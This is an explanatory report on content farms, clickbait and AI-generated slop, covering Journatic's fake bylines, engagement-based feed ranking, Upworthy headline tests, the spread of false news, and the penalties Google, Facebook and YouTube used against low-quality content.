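Timpone told Agence France-Presse that the problem was "very minimal", Rappler reported, and he said the aliases had appeared only on BlockShopper's real-estate items. The San Francisco Chronicle found that a BlockShopper contributor had submitted 32 articles as "Jake Barnes" and 105 under his own name, according to Poynter. But two weeks after the broadcast, Poynter (2012) identified 342 articles on the Houston Chronicle's local sites by "Chad King", who did not exist. They covered crime, school closings, sports and election results, and most dated from September 2010 to February 2011. Another 11 carried the name of a real Journatic copy editor, who said she had not written them.

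When Poynter asked about "Chad King", someone changed most of the bylines to "Journatic News Service" without adding a correction. A person familiar with the process said the name was an internal placeholder used to signal to editors that a story was ready to publish. Mike Fourcher, who had run Journatic's editorial operation, also blamed careless procedures rather than intent to deceive. Nobody corrected the names for well over a year, which suggests that few people at either company were checking.

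A false name keeps readers from finding out who wrote an article, looking at that person's other work and complaining to them about mistakes. It doesn't make the article inaccurate, and Smith said he got his facts right.

### Plagiarism at the Tribune, and the company's defense

On July 13, 2012, the Tribune suspended its use of Journatic over an article about a high-school baseball pitcher. The pitcher's father, who had a background in news, realized that nobody from TribLocal had interviewed his son. Tribune editors found that the freelance writer had lifted one quotation from a competing local paper and invented another from information on a rival website. Poynter (2012) reported that when Fourcher asked for evidence of an interview, the writer said he deleted his notes every week. Journatic dropped him and apologized. A review of his earlier TribLocal articles found no other plagiarism.

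Fourcher resigned the next day after ten weeks in the job. He said the company "implicitly discouraged" high-quality work because it wanted efficiency and profit. Journatic said it had been about to fire him, so neither side was impartial. Ninety Tribune journalists wrote to their editor that the relationship with Journatic threatened the paper's credibility, according to the Benton Institute's *Chicago Tribune staff demands answers from editor over Journatic*.

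Timpone defended his company mainly on economic grounds. Newspapers had cut more than a quarter of their staff since 2000, according to an NPR report republished by Michigan Public, and many could no longer afford to send reporters to collect police logs and school sports results. He believed his company was "saving journalism" by doing this routine work cheaply, which would free local reporters for bigger stories.

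GateHouse Media used Journatic at 28 of its newspapers, hoping to give its own staff more time for original reporting. Instead, its editors spent so much time checking and correcting Journatic's material that they produced less original reporting than planned. GateHouse decided to replace Journatic with a central team of ten of its own employees in Rockford, Illinois, who would do similar work for 30 papers.

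James Macpherson, who ran the website Pasadena Now with one other editorial employee, outsourced openly. He announced that he would send some of his city council coverage to writers in India. By 2012 he was commissioning articles from American and British writers who lived mostly in Mexico and the Philippines. He sent them his own reporting and recordings of meetings, and checked the facts in their articles. He told NPR that this was the only way he could make a profit.

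The Tribune announced in December 2012 that it would resume working with Journatic on a limited basis. The following May, Journatic's Hanke Gratteau complained that coverage of the company had relied on "twisted facts and half-truths". She said there had been a single case of plagiarism, and that major publications had faced similar charges without being treated as harshly. Beaujon (2013), reporting her remarks for Poynter, reminded readers that more than 350 articles in Houston had carried false bylines.

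## What did social media feeds add?

A reader who came across a "Chad King" article on the Houston Chronicle's website at least knew which newspaper had published it. An article's source is less obvious in a social media feed, where it appears among posts from friends and strangers, usually as a headline and a picture with the publisher's name in small type. The reader may never have heard of the site, and may see the article only because an automated system predicted that they would react to it.

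### How a feed differs from a homepage or a search

Editors arrange a homepage, and the people who visit it have chosen that publisher. Visitors can judge the site as a whole, so a run of silly stories may drive regular readers away. People using a search engine at least choose the subject.

A feed starts without a request. The platform has far more posts than a user will ever see and has to guess which ones will hold that user's interest, so it scores each post separately. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe how Twitter did this in April 2023. Its system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether the user would retweet it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether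 they would like it or comment on it. A simplified score of this kind looks like this:

score = (chance of a like × weight) + (chance of a comment × weight) + (chance of a share × weight)

The platform chooses how much each reaction counts. Suppose a like counts for 1, a comment for 10 and a share for 20. An article about the town budget has a 4% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a comment and a 0.1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.08. A dubious crime story has a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.22. The crime story ranks higher although users are only half as likely to like it. Any comments pointing out that the story is false still count in its favor. This formula has no term for accuracy or for the publisher's reputation, though a platform could add one.

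A post's position in a feed strongly affects how many people react to it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which 585 people used a simulated version of Reddit's feed of popular posts. Moving a post from the top of the feed to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would engage with it by about 40%. Participants didn't rate the lower posts as less relevant, less trustworthy or worse in quality.

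TikTok's "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*). Even an unknown account without followers can therefore reach a large audience if the system predicts that people will watch its videos.

Feeds and search engines also suit different subjects. A post in a feed gets most of its readers within about a day, so the lasting subjects that Demand Media preferred have little advantage there. Posts do better with a subject that people will react to immediately and a headline that makes them stop scrolling.

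### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, a US site launched in 2012 to draw attention to social issues, became famous for headlines that held back the point of the story. It treated writing them as an experiment. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, one of its founders' first successes with the technique was a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", which attracted 17 million views after they changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

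Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They picked the most promising and combined each with a picture to make a "package", usually testing four or five packages per story. Upworthy's website showed each visitor one of these at random and recorded the click-through rate:

click-through rate = clicks ÷ number of times shown

One test compared headlines for a story about a little girl and some drawings of children. "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me", which contained a typing error, had a click-through rate of 1.10%. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" got 0.83%, and a more explanatory headline, which referred to something "incredibly troubling" about the world, got 0.60%. If a million people then saw the story in their feeds and clicked at the same rates as the test visitors, the first headline would bring 11,000 readers and the last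 6,000, with no difference in the cost of producing the article.

Upworthy later worked with academics to publish its test records. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used them to test whether negative words attract clicks. The data covered 22,743 tests of about 105,000 headline variations, which Upworthy had shown more than 370 million times, drawing about 5.7 million clicks. Filtering out tests in which the headline never varied, among others, left 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines. The researchers counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, so the subject could not explain any difference in clicks.

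In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, adding 32 clicks per 100,000 showings. At $5 per 1,000 views, those clicks would be worth 16 cents.

The effect is real but small compared with the differences between whole headlines. In the test about the little girl, every headline contained a negative word, yet the best got 83% more clicks than the worst. Some of that gap may be luck. Headlines in the filtered data averaged about 3,800 showings and 52 clicks, so a few dozen people could decide which version won.

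The results for particular emotions are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Words associated with sadness raised the click-through rate, words associated with fear lowered it, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing, unlike clicking, is public. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that negativity helps with sharing too.

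Upworthy's visitors may not be typical, since the site presented itself as a source of positive news, but that makes their preference for negative words more striking. Stories published later in the site's history got fewer clicks. Robertson and colleagues think the style may have worked best while it was new, though a change in who was visiting could also explain the drop.

Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the records, reported that Upworthy had probably failed to properly randomize which version each visitor saw between June 2013 and January 2014. The most likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic and may have shown everyone the same version for a while before moving on to the next. The *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* puts the number of tests that may have been affected at 7,004, or 22%. Robertson and colleagues repeated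 their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

A click-through rate doesn't show whether a headline describes the story fairly. In NPR's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever*, Upworthy's chief executive, Eli Pariser, singled out a headline that began "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind." and gave it two out of ten. The video was about American health care, which readers could not have guessed from the headline. But Upworthy had as many as 87 million visitors a month in 2013, and other publishers widely adopted the style. Facebook later began to demote such posts.

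### Do false stories spread further?

An Upworthy headline might mislead readers about a true story, but the hoax sites that fooled newsrooms in 2014 went further and invented their stories. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known evidence that invented stories have an advantage on social media.

"The Spread of True and False News Online" (2018) covers about 126,000 "cascades" on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. A cascade is an original tweet together with its retweets and the retweets of those retweets. If ten people tweet the same claim independently and nobody retweets them, that makes ten cascades of one tweet each. The original tweets were identified through replies that linked to an investigation of the claim by one of six fact-checking organizations.

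False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them, such as follower count. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of retweet chains spreading false claims routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

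Automated accounts spread true and false claims about equally, so they did not explain the difference, but novelty might. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the rumors with tweets that a sample of users could have seen in the previous 60 days, and the false rumors resembled those tweets less than the true rumors did. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets. If it does, that would favor hoax writers over reporters, because hoax writers can invent surprising events instead of waiting for them to happen.

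The study's most quoted finding is that falsehood spreads "farther, faster, deeper" and more broadly than the truth. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later showed that part of this needs qualifying. According to Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), they compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people and found that the false ones had not traveled through longer chains of retweets or fanned out more widely.

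Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they are about, and false cascades were larger. What remains is a difference in how readily each person passes a story on, which Juul and Ugander compare to how infectious a disease is. A modest difference of this kind can have a big effect. Suppose that every tweet or retweet of a true story leads, on average, to 0.5 more retweets. The average size of a cascade is then:

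1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 tweets

If each tweet of a true story leads to an average of 0.5 more, the average cascade has 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 2 tweets. If the rate for a false story is 70% higher, each tweet leads to 0.85 more, and the average cascade has 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 tweets. The false story's cascade is more than three times as big, even though it spreads by the same route. Juul and Ugander concluded that limiting accounts with huge followings, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains, would slow true stories just as much as false ones.

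The 70% figure may partly reflect how fact-checkers choose claims, since they may pick false ones that are already spreading. To test this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a separate set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organization had covered, and the pattern was almost the same. The results also describe cascades rather than whole stories. True rumors were more likely than false ones to have started over 1,000 separate cascades, so a true story could reach a large audience through many people tweeting it independently. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook had found that the true ones got more shares each, but Vosoughi and colleagues considered that sample too small and too early to settle the matter.

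"News" in this study includes any factual claim in a tweet, even one in a photograph, so the results don't show that a publisher's false articles earn more than its true ones.

The dates matter in deciding how much to blame feed ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016. For most of the period that Vosoughi and colleagues studied, users saw the newest tweets first, and they still passed on false claims more readily than true ones.

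### How Facebook and Google paid for it

People could spread such stories without help from a platform's ranking system, but publishers needed a way to make money from them, and the platforms supplied one. *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, describes how a Facebook program called Instant Articles came to support clickbait farms, content farms that specialize in clickbait for social media.

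Before 2015, article links on Facebook opened on the publisher's own website, where Google usually supplied the ads. That year, Facebook began letting some publishers have their articles open inside its app instead. The pages loaded faster, and Facebook could place its own ads in them and keep 30% of the revenue. The large US and European publishers that joined first soon lost interest because they could earn more elsewhere. In 2016, Facebook opened the program to publishers worldwide, including those in countries where the same payments were worth far more. It reported paying $1.5 billion to publishers and app developers in 2018.

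Facebook did little at first to check the quality of publishers that joined, and it failed to discourage duplication. A farm that posted the same article on several Facebook pages could get up to twice as many clicks with almost no extra work. Pixel Envy's *How Facebook and Google Fund Global Misinformation*, a commentary on the investigation, cites a 2016 report in The Verge that the format's uniform layout made established news outlets hard to distinguish from dubious blogs.

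In Myanmar, where many people treated Facebook as the whole internet, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on the platform in 2015 belonged to legitimate media. A year after Facebook opened Instant Articles worldwide, only two did. By 2018, sites publishing clickbait and false news had taken all ten places. A successful operator of such a site could earn thousands of dollars a month, about ten times the average salary.

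This is strong evidence that legitimate publishers were displaced, but weaker evidence about why. The payments began at about the same time, but a list of ten sites in one country isn't enough to separate their effect from changes in Facebook's ranking or user base. The consequences may have been severe. In August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked Myanmar's security forces, and the crackdown that followed killed at least 10,000 Rohingya. False articles claiming that armed Muslims were gathering in mobs of 1,000 went viral. Hao writes that it's still unclear whether these came mainly from political groups or from people seeking advertising money.

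In the Philippines, a company called Twinmark Media switched from celebrity news to articles promoting Rodrigo Duterte before the 2016 presidential election, which he won. Former employees told researchers and journalists that they did this for profit, having found by experiment that articles in favor of Duterte did well. Many people had assumed that politicians hired the company. Facebook and Google reportedly paid Twinmark as much as $8 million before Facebook removed its pages in 2019, though neither company confirmed the amount.

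Google's AdSense program, which had earlier paid the owners of spam blogs, also funded sites in Macedonia and Kosovo that aimed political stories at Americans before the 2016 presidential election. The clickbait farms that succeeded them also used Facebook's programs. In 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, found that such farms were again reaching large numbers of Americans. According to his internal report, as many as 60% of the web domains in Facebook's Instant Articles program had at one point used the farms' spammy writing tactics. The figure doesn't measure those domains' share of articles, readers or money.

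Allen also found that 75% of the users who saw content from the farms in Macedonia and Kosovo had never followed any of their pages. Facebook's recommendation system had put the content in their feeds. A farm didn't have to persuade anyone to follow its pages, and it could start again with a new page if Facebook removed the old one.

By 2021 the work took very little skill. Hao describes a tutorial that taught operators in Cambodia to find popular YouTube videos in various languages and turn each one into an article with an automated tool. Members of the same online groups shared spreadsheets of links to the most popular Facebook groups in 20 countries. They didn't need to understand their readers' language, because they copied material that had already succeeded. Some operators worked alone, and one person could run as many as 11,000 Facebook accounts.

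After Allen left Facebook, he and Hao found more than 2,000 pages run from Cambodia and Vietnam that behaved like clickbait farms. Facebook spokesperson Joe Osborne disputed the main findings and called the analysis "flawed". He said many of the pages had never made money on Facebook, and only 30 of the Cambodian pages were still making money there. But he also said about half of the Cambodian pages had at some point registered directly for one of the payment programs, more than the 35% the investigation had found. Hao acknowledged that registration did not prove a page had earned anything.

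Osborne said Facebook had introduced new rules, including penalties for pages that pretended to be local to another country. Another Facebook executive objected to confusing "financially motivated spammers" with political influence campaigns. The Twinmark case supports that distinction in motive, but a voter reading one of the company's articles could not have told whether money or politics was behind it. Google agreed that the YouTube channels in the investigation had broken its rules, and it closed them.

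### What ranking caused and what readers chose

Allen's figures suggest that Facebook pushed poor material on people who had not asked for it. The Twitter study suggests that people prefer to share false claims even without a ranking system. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows.

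In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US Twitter users: the ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed considerably more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), and more hostility toward the user's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations.

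Users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site when it ranked their feeds, so ranking evidently kept them there without showing them the political tweets they said they wanted.

Readers' own choices would not have removed the hostility, however. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets each user had rated as most welcome, it was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with more might do better.

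An angry tweet can be accurate and well written, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about slop. A study by Gauthier and colleagues is slightly more direct evidence because it examined which publishers ranking favored. In the summer of 2023, after Twitter had become X, they randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. X's ranking demoted posts by traditional media and promoted conservative content, including posts by political activists. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more with X, and their views on several political issues became more conservative.

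Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect on people's views. This agrees with a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which a chronological feed reduced engagement but had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, mainly those of conservative activists, and that people kept following them after the ranking stopped. The accounts a user follows therefore partly reflect earlier ranking, and so does a chronological feed made from them. Comparisons of the two feeds, like the one by Milli and colleagues, may understate the effect of ranking for this reason.

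Ibrahim and colleagues removed almost all human choice by using automated TikTok accounts. They showed each account either Democratic or Republican videos and recorded more than 280,000 recommendations during the 2024 US election campaign. The two kinds of account then received different amounts of partisan material, and the difference was not symmetrical. Some of the difference may reflect which videos were available on TikTok for each party, rather than how TikTok recommended them.

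Simulations can test changes that outsiders can't make to a real platform. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built a model with separate settings for what users see and how they respond, and fitted it to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In the model, a chronological feed spread users' attention over more accounts and made the audiences of different accounts overlap more. Prompts to think about accuracy slightly narrowed users' attention and barely changed the separation between audiences. The chronological feed and the prompts both reduced engagement. The model can't show whether people retweeted better material, because it tracks only whom they retweeted, not what the tweets contained.

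The most direct evidence on quality comes from Reddit. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2024) estimated what would happen if the site ranked news separately for each user to maximize engagement. People who already tended to engage with less credible publishers would see an even larger share of news from those publishers and engage with it more. On this estimate, readers' habits and the ranking system reinforce each other, so neither is solely to blame.

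Moehring also estimated how much engagement platforms would lose by favoring credible publishers. Promoting these publishers as strongly as possible would reduce total engagement by 5.0%. A milder version would reduce it by only 2.0% and raise credible publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points. Platform staff know about this conflict, according to *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a Tech Policy Press interview about a paper that some of them helped write. Ranking by engagement keeps more users coming back, but it often lowers quality.

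## Did penalties by Google and Facebook reduce low-quality content?

Google and Facebook have both demoted popular low-quality content several times since 2011, even though doing so loses them some engagement. They can penalize a publisher by showing its pages to fewer people or by refusing to share advertising revenue with it. Either penalty reduces an article's revenue but not its cost, so publishers should have less reason to produce cheap articles.

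Each penalty is also a rough natural experiment, because it affected some publishers more than others and outsiders can compare them before and after. In every case, the penalty's effect is hard to isolate because the platforms changed other things at about the same time and readers' habits were changing too.

### Google's Panda update

On February 24, 2011, after many complaints about content farms in its search results, Google changed its ranking system. *Google cuts its content farm subsidy* (Weintraub, 2011) quotes Google's announcement that the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. Google said it was targeting sites that were of little value to users, copied other websites or were "just not very useful". In the announcement, Google did not name any companies or explain how the system recognized such sites. People in the search industry called the change the "Farmer" update until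 Google named it Panda.

Search Engine Land's *Number Crunchers* collected the first estimates of who had lost. The most detailed came from Sistrix, a company that tracks search rankings, which compared results for about a million search terms. Two years later, Search Engine Land's *Google Panda Two Years Later* checked on some of the losers, using figures from another tracking company, Searchmetrics:

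| Site | High rankings lost within days (Sistrix) | Visibility lost after two years (Searchmetrics) | What its owner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Content | 75% | No figure | Renamed the site and deleted over 75,000 articles |
| Suite101 | 79% | 96% | Announced that it would stop publishing articles |
| Mahalo | 71% | 92% | Laid off staff and switched to video |
| HubPages | 67% | 62% | Kept its model but reorganized the site |

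The two companies measured different things, so the HubPages figures don't show a recovery.

Demand Media's eHow, which many people had assumed was the main target, gained from the update. Sistrix counted 324,021 high rankings for it afterward, up from 317,320, and seoClarity also put it among the biggest winners. One likely reason is that eHow competed with the losers for the same searches, so its pages moved up when theirs fell. Demand Media's other sites did worse. Answerbag lost 61% of its high rankings, Trails.com 78% and Livestrong.com 38%. Further ranking changes that year hurt eHow too, and Demand Media commissioned fewer articles.

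Panda may also have demoted sites that Google had no reason to punish. Sistrix's list of losers includes SpringerLink, which gives access to academic journals and books (down 49%), and the Apple news site Cult of Mac (down 80%). But Sistrix estimated these losses from a sample of search terms. When it reported a 73% loss for the gadget blog Ubergizmo, the blog's Hubert Nguyen responded with a chart of Google's own data that showed its search traffic had risen. Search Engine Land suggested that both could be right if the blog had lost many rankings but moved up for other searches.

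The penalty changed what some companies did. Mahalo's founder, Jason Calacanis, announced layoffs of 10% within a week of it. He later gave up on Google's AdSense advertising as a business model and advised publishers to treat search traffic as "a gift that can come and go". Suite101 had told new writers in 2009 to arrange their work so that "the ads, not your words, satisfy the reader's need". Its new chief executive rejected that approach in 2012, found that many contributors were still following it, and decided to drop articles altogether.

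When Yahoo bought Associated Content in 2010, the site was publishing about 10,000 items a week. The 75,000 articles Yahoo later deleted therefore amounted to less than two months' output. Yahoo also imposed stricter guidelines on contributors, which may have mattered more than the deletions.

In the summer of 2011, HubPages tried to get around the penalty by moving its authors' articles to separate subdomains, which search engines can treat as different sites. Its visibility improved for a while, but most of the gain had disappeared by early 2013.

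Google's Panda update is the best evidence that a penalty can reduce the production of cheap articles as well as their audience. It worked on companies that relied on one main source of readers and had to pay their staff from the revenue those readers brought in. But Search Engine Land picked companies already known to have been hurt, so we can't tell from its examples how many others replaced them.

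### Facebook and the fall of Upworthy

Upworthy relied on Facebook much as content farms relied on Google. It told NPR that its monthly visitors fell from a peak of 87 million in late 2013 to 68 million that December, 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million by November 2014. Facebook had announced in December 2013 that it would show "high-quality" articles more prominently in its feed, and many people concluded that this change had caused the fall.

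Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* gave reasons to doubt that Facebook's penalties caused the traffic losses at sites such as Upworthy. Between November and January, the audience-measurement company comScore recorded drops in visitors of 51% at Upworthy, 47% at Elite Daily and 22% at Vice, though its counts for Upworthy were much lower than Upworthy's own. But BuzzFeed, which also depended heavily on social media, grew from 22.6 million visitors to 26 million. Facebook sent Upworthy and Elite Daily far fewer readers in January than in December, but its share of their traffic stayed about the same.

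Facebook's steady share of visits is hard to explain if Facebook alone caused the decline. Suppose a site gets 80 of every 100 visits from Facebook. If Facebook halves those visits and nothing else changes, the site gets 60 visits, of which 40, or 67%, come from Facebook. For the share to stay at 80%, visits from everywhere else have to halve too. This could happen if, as Digiday suggested, readers were losing interest in the stories wherever they found them. It could also happen if most of the other visits began on Facebook, for example when someone found a story there and emailed it to a friend.

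Upworthy denied at the time that Facebook referrals had changed and called its November and December figures a spike. Its chief executive, Eli Pariser, later gave NPR another explanation, that Facebook wanted to promote its own content over other people's. The drop during 2014 was too large and lasted too long to be only the end of a spike, but the published figures don't show how much of it came from a penalty and how much from readers getting bored.

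By 2017 Upworthy's website had about 20 million visitors a month, while the company said its videos and articles were reaching about 200 million people a month in Facebook's feed. These counts aren't comparable, because scrolling past a video takes less commitment than visiting a site, but they suggest that Upworthy kept a large audience on Facebook after losing most of its website visitors.

### How Facebook identified clickbait

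Facebook first detected clickbait by checking whether people clicked on a link and then quickly returned to the feed. It took a quick return as a sign that the article had disappointed them and showed the post to fewer people. In *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, Facebook's 2016 announcement of a second method, Peysakhovich and Hendrix said that the first had helped but that publishers were still relying on clickbait.

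The new method looked at the headline. A team at Facebook reviewed thousands of headlines and checked one another's judgments, using two criteria:

- Does the headline withhold information that readers need to understand what the article is about?
- Does it exaggerate the article and create misleading expectations?

Facebook labeled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait because they either withheld information needed to understand what the article was about ("You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…") or exaggerated the article in a misleading way ("Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!"). It then built a system that looked for phrases common in those headlines but not in others, much as a spam filter does with email. If a Facebook page or website consistently used such headlines, the system demoted all its links. The penalty ended if the publisher stopped using them.

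Software that detects clickbait phrases can check a headline's wording but not whether the story is true. The claim that Islamist militias had seized a dozen airliners in Libya spread around the world in 2014 without teasing phrases. A publisher could also avoid the penalty by rewriting its headlines without changing its articles. In its announcement, Facebook predicted that clickbait sites would lose readers, but it gave no results because the change had not yet taken effect.

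### What happened to referrals in 2017 and 2018

Researchers have studied two more changes that Facebook made. On December 18, 2017, it began demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that beg for likes, shares, comments or votes. In January 2018 it gave priority to posts from friends and family, which left less room for posts from publishers, whatever their quality.

Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits to the same sites from Twitter, which made no such change. If people simply read less news after Christmas, visits from both should fall. Their measure was:

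relative change = (Facebook visits after ÷ before) ÷ (Twitter visits after ÷ before)

For the engagement-bait change, this came to 0.86, a fall of 14%. (The paper also gives the fall as 24%, a subtraction error.) The loss came from the youngest quarter of the sites, whose estimated fall works out at about 37%. The older sites showed no clear effect. Chiou and Tucker think new sites without loyal readers may have used more bait, but they did not examine any posts to check.

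Sites that were good at search-engine optimization recovered within a month, while the others did not. The skilled sites may have replaced their low-quality articles with better ones, or they may have found another way to exploit the ranking. The study doesn't show which, because it measured visits and not the quality of articles.

The evidence for a 14% fall is also weak. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally require. As a check, Chiou and Tucker looked for a difference between October and November, before Facebook had changed anything. The fall they estimated between those months was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the one they attribute to the penalty.

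They found no measurable effect from the January 2018 change, which had alarmed publishers far more. But the margin of error includes anything from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%, and their data end in March 2018.

Australian figures look worse for publishers. Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe (2021) examined 32 large news outlets in *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution*. Between October 2017 and March 2018, Facebook's share of traffic to "social news" sites such as BuzzFeed Australia and Junkee fell from almost 40% to 20%. Google's share rose for every type of outlet, including from about 10% to 20% for online-only news sites. Some publishers told the researchers they had begun working harder on their search rankings.

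The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Half of the Australian fall could have come from the December change, and the American sample consisted mostly of long-established news organizations. Bailo and colleagues make no claim about causes, and they found that Facebook users had been reacting to and sharing fewer news posts since 2016, well before either change. Public broadcasters were the exception, as reactions to their posts rose after January 2018. Facebook had begun using surveys of which news sources people trusted, and this may have helped the broadcasters.

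Clickbait survived the penalties. Facebook was still paying many clickbait farms through Instant Articles while another part of the company was trying to demote clickbait.

### Google's rule against "scaled content abuse"

Google's old spam rule covered automatically generated pages. It didn't apply to content farms whose articles were written by people, and language models made it hard to apply even to machine-written text, because light editing can hide whether a person or a machine wrote it. In March 2024, Google replaced it with a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing large amounts of content to boost search rankings, "whether automation, humans or a combination are involved" (*New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*, 2024). A content farm from 2010 could have broken this rule without using any AI. One of Google's examples is a page that is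 made to look as if it answers a popular search but doesn't.

*Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google enforces its policy against such abuse. Google has never said how many pages are too many. Its automated system, SpamBrain, demotes sites without notice. Human reviewers can also penalize a site, but then the owner gets a written explanation and can appeal. The listed abuses include copying other sites and swapping in synonyms, as spam blog owners did in the 2000s. Those blogs earned money from Google's ads, but pages that violate its search rules are now ineligible for them.

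Google could probably catch some of this material before 2024. In November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward boasted of an "SEO heist" (SEO is search-engine optimization). He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same subjects for the startup Causal. Rijo reports that Causal's visits fell from about 610,000 at the start of October 2023 to 190,000 by the middle of December. This drop suggests that Google penalized the site, but it doesn't prove it.

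In April 2024 Google said that its changes, together with earlier work since 2022, had reduced "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results by 45%, compared with the 40% it had predicted. Nobody outside Google can check the number, because the announcement gives no definition of low quality, no sample and no starting level. The figure also covers only what searchers see, so a publisher could put twice as many junk pages online without affecting it, provided that Google ranked them low enough.

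Search Engine Land's *Google March 2024 core update rollout is now complete* (2024) reported a "swarm" of penalties by human reviewers in the first weeks of the new rule. Google has continued to update its spam detection, and the pace in 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (Southern, 2026) reports that the June update was the second of the year. More updates followed in August and September.

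*The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) reports "huge drops" at affected sites, including one that mass-produced AI-generated pages on a sensitive subject. Penalized sites can also disappear from Google's AI-written answers. Gabe, a consultant who helps companies recover from such penalties, says sites can recover if they remove the spam and avoid adding more, usually for months. His account is useful but hard to verify because he does not name the sites.

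Nobody has published a rate of mistaken penalties. Schwartz (2026) warned in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* that the update, like any other, could cause collateral damage. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) cites a site owner who complained on a help forum of losing 90% of their search traffic in a day in March 2024. That complaint alone doesn't show whether the site deserved the loss.

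It has also become harder to tell from a fall in traffic whether a site was penalized, because both honest and low-quality sites might lose visitors to Google's AI Overviews. These AI-written summaries, which appear above some search results, answer many questions without a click. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of established publishers whose search referrals fell by a median of 10% year over year during eight weeks in mid-2025. The travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell 90% following the introduction of the summaries.

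### Rules for AI videos, music and posts

YouTube mostly penalizes slop by refusing to pay for it. In July 2025 it tightened its rules on "inauthentic" content, which bar channels from earning advertising money with mass-produced or repetitive videos. *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern, 2026) reported that a year later YouTube named three kinds of content that could lose a channel its income: repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative ones, and AI-generated characters discussing sensitive topics. YouTube insisted that it was only clarifying existing rules. The Taiwanese news site TechNews used the old term "content farms" for the targets in its headline, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026).

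AI slop was still common on YouTube months after the first rule. A late 2025 survey by the video-software company Kapwing, cited in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026), found that more than 20% of the videos YouTube showed to new viewers were AI slop. There is no comparable figure from before the rule, so it is unclear whether the share was rising or falling.

By June 2026, YouTube had also terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Kapwing had found 278 popular channels that posted only AI-generated videos, with over 63 billion views in total. Even if all 16 were among them, YouTube removed only about 7% of those views. People who make their own videos without appearing on camera complained that the crackdown was penalizing them too. Their channels are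 easy to confuse with slop channels, which typically don't show a face either.

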